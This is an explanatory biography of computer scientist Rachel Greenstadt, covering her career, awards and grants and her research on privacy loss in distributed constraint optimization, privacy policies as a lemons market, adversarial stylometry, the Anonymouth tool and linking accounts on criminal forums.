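# Rachel Greenstadt: career and research from Harvard to Drexel and NYU Tandon

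## Degrees, posts, honours and service

Rachel Greenstadt is a computer scientist who works on privacy, security and machine learning. She is a professor at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, and in 2008 she founded the Privacy, Security and Automation Lab (PSAL) at Drexel University in Philadelphia. Privacy researchers know her mainly for studying how a program can identify who wrote an anonymous text or piece of software, and how the writer can prevent it. Many also know her for editing the field's journal, chairing its annual symposium and helping to run its main research prize.

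Much of the research uses stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Writers differ in word choice, punctuation and sentence length, so a program trained on writing by several candidates can pick the most likely author of a new text. Researchers call this authorship attribution, or code stylometry when the text is a computer program. Adversarial stylometry covers writers who change their style to avoid being identified.

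A privacy-enhancing technology is a tool or method that limits what others can learn about a person from data. A common example is a browser extension that blocks advertising trackers. Tor, which recurs throughout Greenstadt's work, is a network that hides where a user's internet traffic comes from. It encrypts the traffic in layers and passes it through three relays, most of them run by volunteers, so that no single relay can reveal both who the user is and which site they are visiting.

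### Education and posts

Greenstadt earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from MIT in 2001, a master's in electrical engineering and computer science there in 2002, and a doctorate in computer science from Harvard in 2007, according to NYU Tandon. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, *Q&A with Rachel Greenstadt '07 (Ph.D.)*, she credited her adviser, Mike Smith, with encouraging her to define her own projects. She named six other faculty mentors, including the artificial intelligence researcher Barbara Grosz and the economist and computer scientist David Parkes. She also worked with people at Harvard's law school, school of government and mathematics department. Her doctoral research, on why privacy fails and how to measure its loss, drew on this mix of fields.

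Before Drexel, Greenstadt held shorter posts as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, a research intern at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a visiting scholar with TEAMCORE, a University of Southern California group that studied systems of cooperating software agents.

Greenstadt began at Drexel as an assistant professor and was an associate professor by July 2015. The stated aim of her lab, PSAL, was to design autonomous systems that people can trust with important data and decisions. Weber and Yoo (2017) reported in *Institute Overview*, a survey of cybersecurity work at Drexel, that much of the lab's recent work used machine learning to understand written communication. Greenstadt planned to spend a sabbatical in autumn 2015 partly in Belgium and partly in Berkeley, where her former student Sadia Afroz was a postdoctoral researcher.

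Greenstadt moved to New York in the academic year 2018–19. She was still at Drexel in September 2018, but *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration* (McDonald, Hill and colleagues, 2019), which she co-authored for a conference in May 2019, lists her affiliation as New York University. She joined as an associate professor (Harvard SEAS, *Greenstadt joins NYU*) and continued PSAL there. She had already written several papers with Damon McCoy, who studies cybercrime and was then an assistant professor in the same department.

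Greenstadt was promoted to full professor between the spring of 2023 and July 2024. NYU Tandon still called her an associate professor when it announced its faculty awards for 2023. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Greenstadt Receives Tandon Jacobs Award* (2024), dated July, lists her as professor and interim director of the doctoral programme in computer science and engineering. The centre's undated staff profile, NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Rachel Greenstadt*, also lists the interim directorship, but its newest honour is from 2023, so she may no longer hold the post.

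### Prizes

The first of the paper prizes went largely to students. In 2012, *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"*, a paper on helping writers disguise their style, won the Andreas Pfitzmann Best Student Paper Award at the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), the field's annual meeting. Andrew McDonald, Afroz, Aylin Caliskan and Ariel Stolerman wrote it with Greenstadt at Drexel. The rules in PETS's *The Andreas Pfitzmann Best Student Paper Award* require a student to have written all or most of the paper and to present it at the symposium, where the judges consider the quality of the talk as well as the science.

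A year later, Greenstadt won the PET Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies, which NYU mentions in most of its short biographies of her. PETS lists the 2013 winner as *Adversarial Stylometry*, which Michael Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt had published in a security journal in November 2012. The prize is now named after Caspar Bowden, a campaigner against mass surveillance who helped to create it, and comes with $3,000 and a statue, according to PETS's *The Caspar Bowden Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. In 2018, one of the two runners-up was Greenstadt's paper with Rebekah Overdorf, Marc Juarez, Gunes Acar and Claudia Diaz on how easily an eavesdropper can recognise visits to onion services, which are sites that people can reach only through Tor.

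In August 2020, USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, gave a Distinguished Paper Award to a study of intimate partner surveillance, in which one partner spies on the other's devices and accounts. Emily Tseng of Cornell was the first of eight authors. The team examined five online forums whose members openly traded surveillance methods. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity called it the first measurement study of the subject in *Greenstadt and McCoy Twice-Honored for Study of Intimate Partner Surveillance Strategies* (2020). The paper also took third place in that year's Internet Defense Prize, which Facebook funds and awards with USENIX. Third place was worth $40,000 of the $200,000 total, according to Meta Research's *Facebook awards $200,000 to 2020 Internet Defense Prize winners at USENIX Security* (2020).

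The Computing Research Association (CRA) lists a Best Paper Award from CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers, in its biography of Greenstadt, but gives neither a title nor a year. CSCW's 2024 list, *Paper Awards and Recognitions*, includes her paper *Stoking the Flames* as an honourable mention, one rank below Best Paper. The paper studies escalation in an online harassment community, and its first author is Kejsi Take. Best Papers make up 1% of submissions at CSCW and honourable mentions another 3%. The biography may refer to an earlier paper, or it may list this honourable mention as a Best Paper Award by mistake.

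Greenstadt's most recent personal award is for teaching, NYU Tandon's Jacobs Excellence in Education Innovation Award for 2023. The school gives it to one person or group a year, with $5,000 from a gift by Joseph Jacobs. NYU Tandon's *2023 Tandon Faculty Awards* cited her "inclusive and interactional strategies" in the classroom. NYU Tandon also lists a fellowship from the US Department of Homeland Security but gives no year.

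### Grants and what they paid for

Two of the honours in Greenstadt's biographies came with research money. One is membership of the Computer Science Study Group run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Greenstadt described it to Harvard SEAS as a group of 12 junior faculty members. DARPA first pays for them to learn how the department works and what risks it faces, and they can then win up to three years of funding for research that the government might use. The education included a jump from a 34-foot tower built for training paratroopers. She called selection for the group her proudest achievement since the doctorate, and said the money had let her build up the lab. The first phase of the money funded a study of what automated analysis of language can and cannot do, and the second funded a study of the same question when the writer is trying to defeat the analysis.

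The other is a CAREER grant, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to promising early-career researchers. It ran from February 2013 and paid for what Greenstadt called privacy analytics. Companies already used machine learning to draw conclusions from people's data, and she wanted to give people similar tools to use on their own data. According to CPS-VO's *CAREER*, the project abstract, such tools would help users manage their private information and the way they present themselves online. Among other things, the tools were to determine which data a user considers sensitive and in what contexts to share it. About 25 undergraduates were to take part in the research, and the plan also included teaching tools for the general public and courses for a master's programme in security.

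Weber and Yoo list the CAREER grant as $418,056, ending in January 2018. Grantome, a site that collects public grant records, lists a total of $494,747 and an end date one year later, which suggests that the grant was extended with extra money. The table below uses Weber and Yoo's figures for the grants that Greenstadt led at Drexel.

| Project | Funder | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and potential of automated linguistic analysis | DARPA (study group, phase I) | 2010–2011 | $99,926 |
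| Adversarial linguistic analysis | DARPA (study group, phase II) | 2011–2013 | $393,399 |
| Secure computing research for users' benefit | Intel | 2011–2014 | $540,000 |
| Behaviour-based access control | Air Force Research Laboratory and Raytheon BBN | 2011–2014 | $292,588 |
| Active authentication through language, with Moshe Kam and Patrick Juola | DARPA | 2012–2013 | $699,379 |
| Privacy analytics for end-users (CAREER) | NSF | 2013–2018 | $418,056 |
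| Cybercrime science, with Andrea Forte | NSF | 2013–2016 | $188,676 |
| Attribution of malicious binaries | DARPA | 2017–2019 | $599,729 |

DARPA provided a little over half of the money in the table. The agency's interest makes sense, because a method that recognises a writer can also confirm that the person typing at a computer is its rightful user (the aim of active authentication) or link malicious software to its maker. Greenstadt was also a partner in two NSF grants led by her Drexel colleague Kapil Dandekar, one for securing wireless networks with adjustable antennas and the other for building up the university's cybersecurity teaching.

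### Editing, chairing and speaking

Greenstadt was co-editor-in-chief of *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (PoPETs) for the 2017 volume, with Claudia Diaz and Damon McCoy, and for the 2018 volume, with McCoy and Carmela Troncoso. Papers go through journal-style review, according to the *Call for Papers* of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), and the accepted ones appear in PoPETs and make up the talks at PETS. The editors-in-chief oversee the reviewers and their decisions, and so determine which papers are presented at the field's main meeting that year.

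Drexel hosted PETS in Philadelphia in the summer of 2015, according to Drexel News' *Inside Philadelphia's Growing Internet Privacy Community* (2015), and Greenstadt was general chair, responsible for staging the event. She chaired the PET Award selection committee with Ian Goldberg in 2014 and with Nick Hopper in 2015, and was an ordinary member in 2013, 2019 and 2020.

Her largest job of this kind was outside the privacy community. In 2021 she and Michael Bailey were programme chairs of the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main computer security conferences, and were in charge of choosing its papers. Researchers submitted more than 1,000 papers that year and seven won Distinguished Paper Awards, according to Maryland Today's *Researchers find sex workers vulnerable to digital dangers*. Greenstadt has also chaired the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security several times,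 which suits her work across the two subjects. NYU Tandon describes much of her other committee work as building ties between security, AI and usability researchers.

Greenstadt also speaks at hacker conferences, whose audiences are largely practitioners and hobbyists. Her entry in InfoconDB, a database of such talks, lists DEF CON 14 (2006) and 26 (2018), ShmooCon in 2009, and the 31st and 32nd Chaos Communication Congress in Germany. When she moved to New York, she told NYU Tandon that academic security researchers and hackers can learn a lot from each other.

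At Drexel she taught courses on machine learning, network security, privacy, and security and human behaviour. She was a longtime adviser to the university's Women in Computing Society and took part in the Grace Hopper Conference for women in computing. She told Harvard SEAS that the low number of women in the field creates pressure to represent one's gender, which she felt in her own successes and failures. She had benefited from mentors of both sexes and wanted to make the field less isolating for younger women.

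### Reasons for working on privacy

In the same interview, Greenstadt gave a political reason for choosing her subject. She was interested in how the ease of storing, sending and analysing electronic data "changes the balance of power in our society", chiefly between large organisations and individuals but also in close personal relationships. She was still an assistant professor, so she said this at least five years before the prize-winning paper on partners who spy on each other.

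Greenstadt argued that more computing power and more connected devices have made people more productive, and that the gains are large enough that society keeps connecting new things to an infrastructure with known security problems. Meanwhile, ordinary social life has come to require giving away a great deal of information to companies and neighbours. She saw her field's task as finding ways to keep the gains without sacrificing privacy or security.

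Interviewers have often asked Greenstadt how she got started, and she distrusts her own answer. In eighth grade, she and some friends did a history project on codes in the Pacific War. She borrowed a library book of encryption programs in BASIC, a simple programming language, typed them into an Apple IIe and made secret messages. The story is true, but at the time she wanted to be an architect or a science fiction writer, and she was just as interested in ancient Egypt and Dadaist art. She went to MIT for architecture and tried computer science mainly to find a summer job, she told the Philadelphia technology site Technical.ly in *Why Drexel's Rachel Greenstadt is a big deal*.

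Greenstadt objects that a neat story can discourage people. A student who reads about someone programming at 14 may conclude that the field is closed to anyone who started later, and she thought this especially likely among members of underrepresented groups. She told Technical.ly that she favoured "different routes into computer science" and that it is never too late to take one.

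## Doctoral research at Harvard: why privacy fails and how to measure its loss

Greenstadt's first publication came from MIT. In *Covert Messaging through TCP Timestamps*, Giffin, Greenstadt and colleagues (2003) described how to hide messages in the time stamps that computers attach to ordinary internet traffic, a method they had presented in 2002. In later slides, *Covert Channels*, she noted that the last digits of a time stamp look random on a slow connection, which helps conceal a hidden message, and called the scheme "broken in some ways".

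In her interview with Harvard SEAS, she credited her Harvard adviser, Michael D. Smith, and her mentors Barbara Grosz and David Parkes, as well as Mema Roussopoulos, H. T. Kung, Greg Morrisett and Stuart Shieber. Her page on Academic Tree, which records who supervised whom, lists her 2007 dissertation as *Improving Privacy in Distributed Constraint Optimization*. It concerns software that plans on behalf of several people who want to keep their reasons private. One of her most cited papers is on a different subject and began as a conversation among friends.

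### Privacy policies as a market for lemons

In her first year of graduate school, Greenstadt was in Lowell House, a Harvard residence, talking with undergraduates she had met through the university's science fiction association about why people don't read website privacy policies. Two of the group were computer scientists and one was studying government. They decided to treat the question as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose.

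*Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) applies the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to web privacy. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer only an average price. Owners of good cars leave the market rather than sell at that price. The average quality falls, buyers offer even less, and eventually only lemons are left. Websites that respect privacy are like the good cars. Visitors cannot tell which sites these are, so a site gains little by refusing to sell visitors' data.

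A seller of good cars can sometimes avoid the problem with a signal of quality, such as a warranty. Websites have signals too, including privacy policies, certification seals and P3P, a privacy policy format that browsers can read automatically. But these signals are hard to interpret, and checking them takes effort. Vila and colleagues therefore added this effort to the model, which they called a lemons market with testing.

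The model has two players, a consumer and a firm that runs a website. The consumer chooses whether to check the site, and the firm chooses whether to respect privacy or sell the data. Six quantities determine what each of them gains:

- B is the consumer's benefit from using the site.
- T is the consumer's cost of checking it.
- V is the consumer's loss if the firm sells the data.
- P is the firm's benefit from the transaction.
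- S is the firm's cost of sending a signal that guarantees privacy.
- I is the firm's income from selling the data.

| | Firm respects privacy | Firm sells data |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer checks | Consumer B − T; firm P − S | Consumer −T; firm 0 |
| Consumer does not check | Consumer B; firm P − S | Consumer B − V; firm P + I |

If a consumer checks and finds that the firm sells data, the consumer leaves and loses only the effort of checking. That effort, T, is an average over all sites because people have to decide whether to read a policy before they know how hard it will be to read.

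No combination of fixed choices is stable. If every firm respects privacy, checking wastes consumers' time, so they stop. Firms can then sell data without losing business, and they do. Consumers start checking again, firms go back to respecting privacy, and the cycle repeats. The two sides balance when some firms respect privacy, some consumers check, and neither side gains by changing. At that point the share of firms selling data is T/(V − B), and the share of consumers checking is (I + S)/(P + I).

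Suppose, with invented numbers, that B and P are 10, T is 2, V is 30, S is 1 and I is 5. Then 10% of firms sell data and 40% of consumers check. A consumer gains 7 on average whether or not they check, and a firm gains 9 on average whether or not it sells. If firms write longer and vaguer policies and T doubles to 4, the share of firms selling data doubles to 20%, but the share of consumers checking stays at 40% because it depends only on the firms' gains and costs. Consumers' average gain falls from 7 to 4, while firms still gain 9.

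Firms can raise T in this way or lower it by using uniform standards, so Vila and colleagues concluded that even the balance point is unstable. New firms entering the market can also move it. As evidence for the cycle, they noted that people began paying attention to privacy in the late 1990s, after many abuses. Privacy policies then spread, and a 2002 survey found that sites' handling of data had improved. This history fits the model, but it covers at most one turn of the cycle, and they were unsure which stage the market had reached.

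Under this model, people who say that they value privacy but skip the policies may be making a sensible choice, since checking is worthwhile only when the expected harm is greater than the effort. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor later calculated that an average person would need about 250 working hours a year to read the policies of every site they visit, according to Stanford CIS's *To Read All Those Web Privacy Policies, Just Take A Month Off*. The formula also implies that someone who gains more from a site than they would lose from the sale of their data never has a reason to check.

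Several simplifications limit these results. The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth and that a firm caught selling data loses only that transaction, with no fines or lawsuits. Consumers in the model cannot avoid a site without checking it first, although in practice many people stay away from sites they distrust. The model also treats word of mouth only as another way of checking, so it does not capture how one careful reader can warn thousands of others.

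Legal scholars have taken up the lemons argument. To explain why websites rarely compete on privacy, *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) cites both this argument and Joseph Turow, who concluded from interviews with people in online marketing that competition pushes firms towards more invasive practices. However, the lemons argument depends on people not knowing what sites do. If most users of a large service know that it collects their data and use the service anyway, a lack of information cannot be the main reason the service does not offer more privacy.

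### Why distributed planning still leaks data

For her dissertation, Greenstadt moved from studying whether people can trust a site with their data to studying how much a system reveals as it runs. In distributed constraint optimization (DCOP), several software agents, each acting for one person or organisation, find the joint plan with the lowest total cost. To schedule a meeting, for example, each agent holds its user's time preferences, and the agents exchange messages until they settle on the time that is best for the group.

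Greenstadt (2006), in *Privatizing Constraint Optimization*, gave the example of Sally in Human Resources, whose calendar includes cancer support group meetings. Sally wants a meeting time that suits everyone but doesn't want her colleagues to learn why some hours are bad for her. Another example was a disaster relief effort in which governments, companies and charities pool resources but otherwise distrust each other.

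Early systems sent everyone's constraints to one central server, which could see all of them. Researchers developed distributed methods partly to avoid this, and assumed these methods were more private because no single computer held all the data. But agents still have to tell each other how they rate different plans, and those ratings depend on private preferences, so an agent can often infer what another user wants from a message.

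Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) proposed *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, a framework for measuring this leakage. Suppose three agents are choosing between 9 am and 4 pm, and each user is either available or unavailable at each time. Before any messages are sent, each user could be in any of four states. A message showing that one user is unavailable at 9 am rules out two of that user's four possible states. The framework measures privacy loss by comparing what other agents could believe about a user before and after the negotiation. The team applied it to two distributed algorithms and found that a central server often protected privacy better, which undermined one of the main reasons for using DCOP.

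### Measuring the loss

Greenstadt worked with three members of that team at the University of Southern California, Jonathan Pearce, Emma Bowring and Milind Tambe, to find out whether newer algorithms had the same problem. They simulated seven small scheduling problems with three or four agents each in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (2005), a draft of work they published in 2006. Every agent knew who had to attend which meeting and how much each meeting was worth. Only the value each user placed on keeping a time slot free was private.

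They ran each algorithm ten times per setting and scored the privacy loss from 0 (other agents learned nothing) to 1 (every agent learned everything). Their main measure counted, on a logarithmic scale, how many values another agent still could not rule out for each time slot. If a slot could have three values and a message ruled out one, the loss for that slot was about 0.37. Using a central server gave a loss of 0.33 with three agents and 0.25 with four, because one agent learned everything and the others learned nothing.

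| Algorithm | How agents send costs | Privacy loss compared with a central server |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | One cost at a time, without waiting for turns | Lower in all seven problems |
| DPOP | One large table from each agent to the next one up | Significantly lower in six of seven |
| SynchID | One cost at a time, in fixed turns | Lower, but higher than Adopt |
| SynchBB | Up and down the chain of agents | Often higher |

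Greenstadt and colleagues put the loss from Adopt and DPOP at less than half that of the central server, although one of their figures for Adopt, 0.18 in a three-agent problem, is slightly more than half. The DPOP result surprised them because they had expected its large tables to reveal far more than Adopt's short messages. Adopt's lack of fixed turns helped protect privacy, because an agent that received a cost often could not tell how many other users' preferences had gone into it. The researchers had expected Adopt's many messages to increase its loss. This protection was fragile. When they assumed that agents could identify the users behind each message, Adopt's loss in the same problem rose from 0.18 to 0.28. A careless programmer could give this information away, for example by building the costs from a large fixed number that agents could use to count the users involved.

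The favourable results came from agents that used fairly simple reasoning, so they show only the minimum an agent could learn. To find out how much more an agent could learn from DPOP, the team generated every combination of preferences, ran the algorithm on each, and kept those that produced the messages the agent had received. This took days instead of hours. Against an agent willing to do this, DPOP protected privacy no better than the central server, and sometimes less well. DPOP is therefore hard to call private in general, although it makes snooping more laborious.

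Privacy loss also varied widely between users, which the averages didn't show. In a chain of agents, the one at the top lost no privacy and the one at the bottom lost the most. Arranging the agents in a branching tree makes DPOP faster, but it increased the loss because agents near the top received totals from smaller groups. But every distributed algorithm did better than the central server when the team counted only what the best-informed agent learned. Someone who mainly fears a single powerful observer therefore has a stronger reason to choose DCOP than someone who worries about small leaks to several colleagues.

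Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe (2006) presented this work to a general artificial intelligence audience in *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization*. The problems were small and simulated, which the researchers defended by arguing that people usually negotiate only a few meetings at a time.

### SSDPOP: hiding costs with secret sharing

Greenstadt then tried to reduce the leakage with Grosz and her adviser, Smith. In *SSDPOP* (2007), they added secret sharing to DPOP. Secret sharing splits a number into shares that reveal nothing about it until someone has enough of them to reconstruct it. The new algorithm kept DPOP's structure, needed little extra computation, and reduced privacy loss by 29–88% on average.

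Scheduling a meeting between three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, shows where DPOP leaks private information and how secret sharing can help. The example uses invented numbers and the simplest form of secret sharing, and it omits the details of the published algorithm. Each person has a private cost for meeting at 9 am, 1 pm and 4 pm. Their agents form a chain, with Ana's at the top, Ben's in the middle and Carla's at the bottom.

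In ordinary DPOP, Carla's agent sends her costs of 3, 1 and 0 to Ben's agent, which reveals exactly how she feels about each time. Ben's agent adds his own costs of 0, 1 and 3 and sends the totals of 3, 2 and 3 to Ana's agent. Ana's agent adds her costs of 2, 0 and 1, finds that 1 pm has the lowest total, and sends the decision back down. Carla loses the most privacy and Ana loses none, as in the experiments.

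With secret sharing, the agents do the following:

1. Carla's agent splits each cost into two random-looking shares that add up to it, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, it splits 3 into 7 and 6, which add up to 13.
2. It sends one set of shares to Ben's agent and the other directly to Ana's.
3. Ben's agent adds his costs to its shares and passes the results up to Ana's.
4. Ana's agent adds its own shares, which cancels out the randomness and leaves the combined costs of Ben and Carla.
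5. It adds Ana's costs, picks the time with the lowest total and announces it.

| | 9 am | 1 pm | 4 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's costs | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares sent to Ben's agent | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Shares sent to Ana's agent | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben's costs | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben's message to Ana's agent | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben's and Carla's combined costs | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana's costs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 4 |

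The group still meets at 1 pm, but Ben's agent has received only random digits from Carla's. Some information still leaks, because Ana's agent has the sum of Ben's and Carla's costs for 1 pm, which is 2, so neither cost can be higher than 2. SSDPOP did not remove all privacy loss either, but reduced it by 29%.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. If Ana's and Ben's agents compare their shares, they can add 7 and 6 to recover Carla's cost for 9 am, and do the same for the other times. In *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm*, Tassa and colleagues (2019) noted that earlier privacy-preserving DCOP algorithms had all assumed that agents do not collude. They proposed the first one that resists collusion, and built it on the same branch-and-bound method as SynchBB, the algorithm that had leaked the most in Greenstadt's experiments. But their algorithm works only if a majority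 of the agents are honest, so it could not guarantee Carla's privacy against Ana and Ben together.

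## The Drexel lab: identifying and disguising authors

Greenstadt's dissertation dealt with software that reveals its users' preferences through the messages it sends. At Drexel she turned to how writing style can reveal a person's identity. A whistleblower can use Tor to hide where a letter came from, but the anonymity tools of the time did not disguise its style.

*Deceiving Authorship Detection Tools to Write Anonymously* lists PSAL's members in 2011 as Greenstadt, five graduate students and two undergraduates. Sadia Afroz led the work on detecting deception, and Ariel Stolerman was lead developer of JStylo, a program that identifies authors. Andrew McDonald, an undergraduate, led development of Anonymouth, which helps authors hide their identity. Greenstadt wanted to build tools that people could use, but the lab had no designers or full-time engineers. She told Technical.ly that the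 lab released "research code, not production code".

### Hiding a writing style

Most stylometry researchers had assumed that writers were not trying to fool them. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (2009), Michael Brennan, then a doctoral student in the lab, and Greenstadt tested what happens when writers do try. They collected about 5,000 words of formal writing from each of 15 people, although a later paper counts only 12 people in the published collection. Each participant then wrote 500 words about their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, and another 500 about their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. The participants had no training in stylometry and spent 30 to 40 minutes on the two passages.

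Brennan and Greenstadt tried three attribution methods on groups of two to five authors. One compared word lengths, letters and punctuation, and averaged 95% accuracy on ordinary writing. A neural network using nine measures, such as sentence length, averaged 78.5%. The third compared choices between synonyms and averaged about 92%. It gave extra weight to a shared word like "verdant" because the writer could have chosen "green" or "lush" instead.

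All three methods did about as well as random guessing on the disguised passages. They attributed 68–91% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the method, and identified the real author less than 5% of the time on average.

Daniel Domscheit-Berg, then a spokesman for WikiLeaks, heard a talk on adversarial stylometry at a hacker conference that December. He later wrote that stylometry software would have shown that the same two people had written all the organisation's press releases, document summaries and correspondence.

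In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt repeated the experiment with 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier writing. The team drew 1,000 random groups at each of eight sizes, from 5 to 40 authors, so that a few distinctive writers could not skew the results. They also replaced the punctuation method with a 557-feature method adapted from Writeprints, a leading system.

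Even the simple neural network threatened ordinary writers' anonymity. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 25% as the groups grew, but a random guess among 40 authors is right only 2.5% of the time. When writers disguised their style, accuracy again fell to about chance for every method except the one with 557 features. Imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time. Many participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and the passages did contain shorter sentences and simpler words.

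Machine translation disguised authors poorly. The team translated passages into German, Japanese or both and then back into English. The synonym method still identified 75% of authors after the double translation, compared with 84.5% before any translation. Translation also garbled the text. McCarthy's line about things in your head staying there forever came back as one beginning "You are dead, that there always is set".

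Everyone who hid their style in the experiment also switched from academic or professional writing to describing a neighbourhood, and no comparison group described a neighbourhood without trying to hide. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the change of subject. Wang, Juola and Riddell repeated the study in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026). In a 2022 draft, they reported similar results but concluded that the original team had overstated the protection because it lacked a control group. They also found that translation should be re-examined.

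After Drexel, Brennan worked on technology and society at the Ford Foundation.

### Detecting the disguise

Investigators may be able to tell that a writer is hiding their identity even when they can't identify the writer. *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, a 2012 paper by Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, describes a program trained to sort passages from 68 authors into ordinary, disguised and imitative writing. The program scored 96.6% overall on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, though this figure was raised by the ordinary passages, which made up most of the set. It scored 89.5% on disguised passages and 85% on imitations.

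The subject of the passages may again have helped the program. All the imitations described a day in the third person, and all the disguised passages described a neighbourhood. Afroz and her co-authors replied that the program did equally well without topic words, and that the most useful features were mostly function words, such as "till" and "onto", which carry little meaning. But their list of the most useful features for imitations also included "he", "she", "her" and "herself", which people told to write in the third person would use anyway.

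A harder test supports this doubt. The team tested the program on winning entries from contests to imitate Ernest Hemingway and William Faulkner, and it recognised only 57.1% as imitations. The contest winners were also better writers and had more time, so topic was not the only difference.

The program also failed on a long-running hoax. Thomas MacMaster, an American man, had written the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* as a Syrian woman named Amina Arraf. The program flagged only 14% of the posts as deceptive. Ordinary authorship attribution did better, assigning 54% of them to MacMaster when the other choices were his wife and his own earlier writing as Amina. On an internet discussion group, however, he had kept the two voices so separate that none of Amina's posts looked like his. A short disguise can hide who wrote a text, but readers can often tell that the writing is disguised. Writers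 find a long disguise hard to keep up, though it looks natural.

### Anonymouth

Participants in these experiments had to guess which habits gave them away. Anonymouth measured the habits for them. The lab introduced the program in its prize-winning student paper of 2012, *Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"*. A revised version, described in *Anonymouth Revamped* (2013), worked as follows:

1. The user loads the document to disguise, samples of their own earlier writing, and samples by at least three other people.
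2. JStylo measures the style of all the texts and shows how strongly the document points to the user.
3. Anonymouth looks for groups of similar values in the texts and uses them to propose several sets of targets for the document. It tests each set against JStylo and keeps the one that gives the most anonymity.
4. It suggests other ways to phrase ideas, along with things to add or remove.
5. The user edits the document, runs the measurement again, and repeats the process until satisfied.

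For example, if a user averages 26 words per sentence and several of the other writers average about 15, Anonymouth might aim for 15 and the user would split some long sentences. (These numbers are invented.)

In the first user study, 80% of participants anonymised their documents against a fixed set of authors and a limited set of features. But they found it difficult to change a finished text, and the disguise failed against larger feature sets. A user who evades detection by one program may only have learned to avoid the features it measures.

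The advice was another problem. The first version told people to use certain features, including short strings of letters, more or less often, which is where the paper's title comes from. Its developers later admitted that these suggestions had made the tool "completely unusable". Removing a pair of letters from a page without damaging the meaning is harder than shortening a sentence.

Anonymouth still attracted press attention, partly because Patrick Juola's stylometric analysis had helped identify J. K. Rowling as the crime novelist Robert Galbraith. The New Republic described Anonymouth as a work in progress that might have helped her.

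Stolerman used JStylo for much of his own research. In his doctoral thesis, *Authorship Verification*, Stolerman (2015) also studied how to identify a writer's native language and how to confirm a computer user's identity from their typing. His Classify-Verify method first picks the most likely author and then checks whether the match is good enough to accept. Without the second step, an attribution program always picks someone from its list, even when the real author is not on it.

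### Linking accounts on criminal forums

Criminal forums were a difficult test for stylometry because their members wrote short messages in several languages, used slang that replaced letters with numbers, and mixed conversation with lists of stolen card details. *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), by Afroz, Caliskan-Islam, Stolerman, Greenstadt and Damon McCoy, studied the leaked databases of four such forums.

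They first tried ordinary attribution. Removing product lists from the messages and adding slang and language-specific features improved accuracy by 10–15%. The table shows precision, the share of texts assigned to an author that the author had written.

| Forum | Main language | Public messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiChat | Russian | 44.4% (1,459 authors) | 84% (25 authors) |
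| BlackhatWorld | English | 72% (81) | 80.7% (35) |
| Carders | German | 60.3% (346) | 82.8% (210) |
| L33tCrew | German | 68.8% (1,215) | 77.2% (479) |

Private messages gave better results because they were more like conversation and less like advertising. The figures cover only prolific members, since the program needed about 4,500 words from each author for training. On Carders, 346 of 8,425 accounts had enough text for the test on public messages.

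The larger aim was to find people with more than one account, which the forums banned because it let members cheat one another. Doppelgänger Finder takes one account, A, off the list of candidates and estimates the probability that each of the others wrote A's messages. It does this for every account and then multiplies the two probabilities for each pair. If B has a 0.6 probability of having written A's messages and A has a 0.5 probability of having written B's, the score is 0.3, which makes them a plausible match. If the second probability is only 0.02, the score drops to 0.012. Requiring a match in both directions helps to exclude accounts that resemble many others.

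Researchers had usually tested such methods by splitting one person's writing in two and checking whether the program could match the two parts. Afroz and her colleagues instead used accounts and blogs that people had kept separately. On blogs, the program found 94% of the true pairs, and 90% of the pairs it proposed were correct. On forums, it found 82%, and 85% of its proposed pairs were correct. The researchers identified people who belonged to more than one forum by matching email addresses, and someone who reuses an address may not be trying very hard to hide.

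The team then searched Carders for unknown pairs and checked the results by hand. They found at least ten, plus three probable ones. One member had been creating accounts to sell to others.

After her postdoctoral post in Berkeley, Afroz worked at the International Computer Science Institute there and at the antivirus company Avast.

Rebekah Overdorf, another doctoral student, studied people who write on different kinds of sites. *Blogs and Twitter Feeds*, from 2014, reports 93% accuracy for matching blogs to blogs among 15 authors, but 25% for matching Twitter feeds to blogs with standard methods. An adapted Doppelgänger Finder raised the lower figure to about 89%. In *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) found a similar gap with standard methods, which were 83.5% accurate within one kind of site and 34.3% accurate across kinds. Overdorf later became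 an assistant professor at the University of Lausanne.

### Recognising programmers

Code has much stricter rules than prose, which might seem to leave little room for style. But two programmers can solve the same problem quite differently. Both of these functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```c
int total(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        sum += i;
    return sum;
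}
```

```c
int total(int n)
{
  int s=0, k=1;
  while(k<=n) { s=s+k; k++; }
  return s;
}
```

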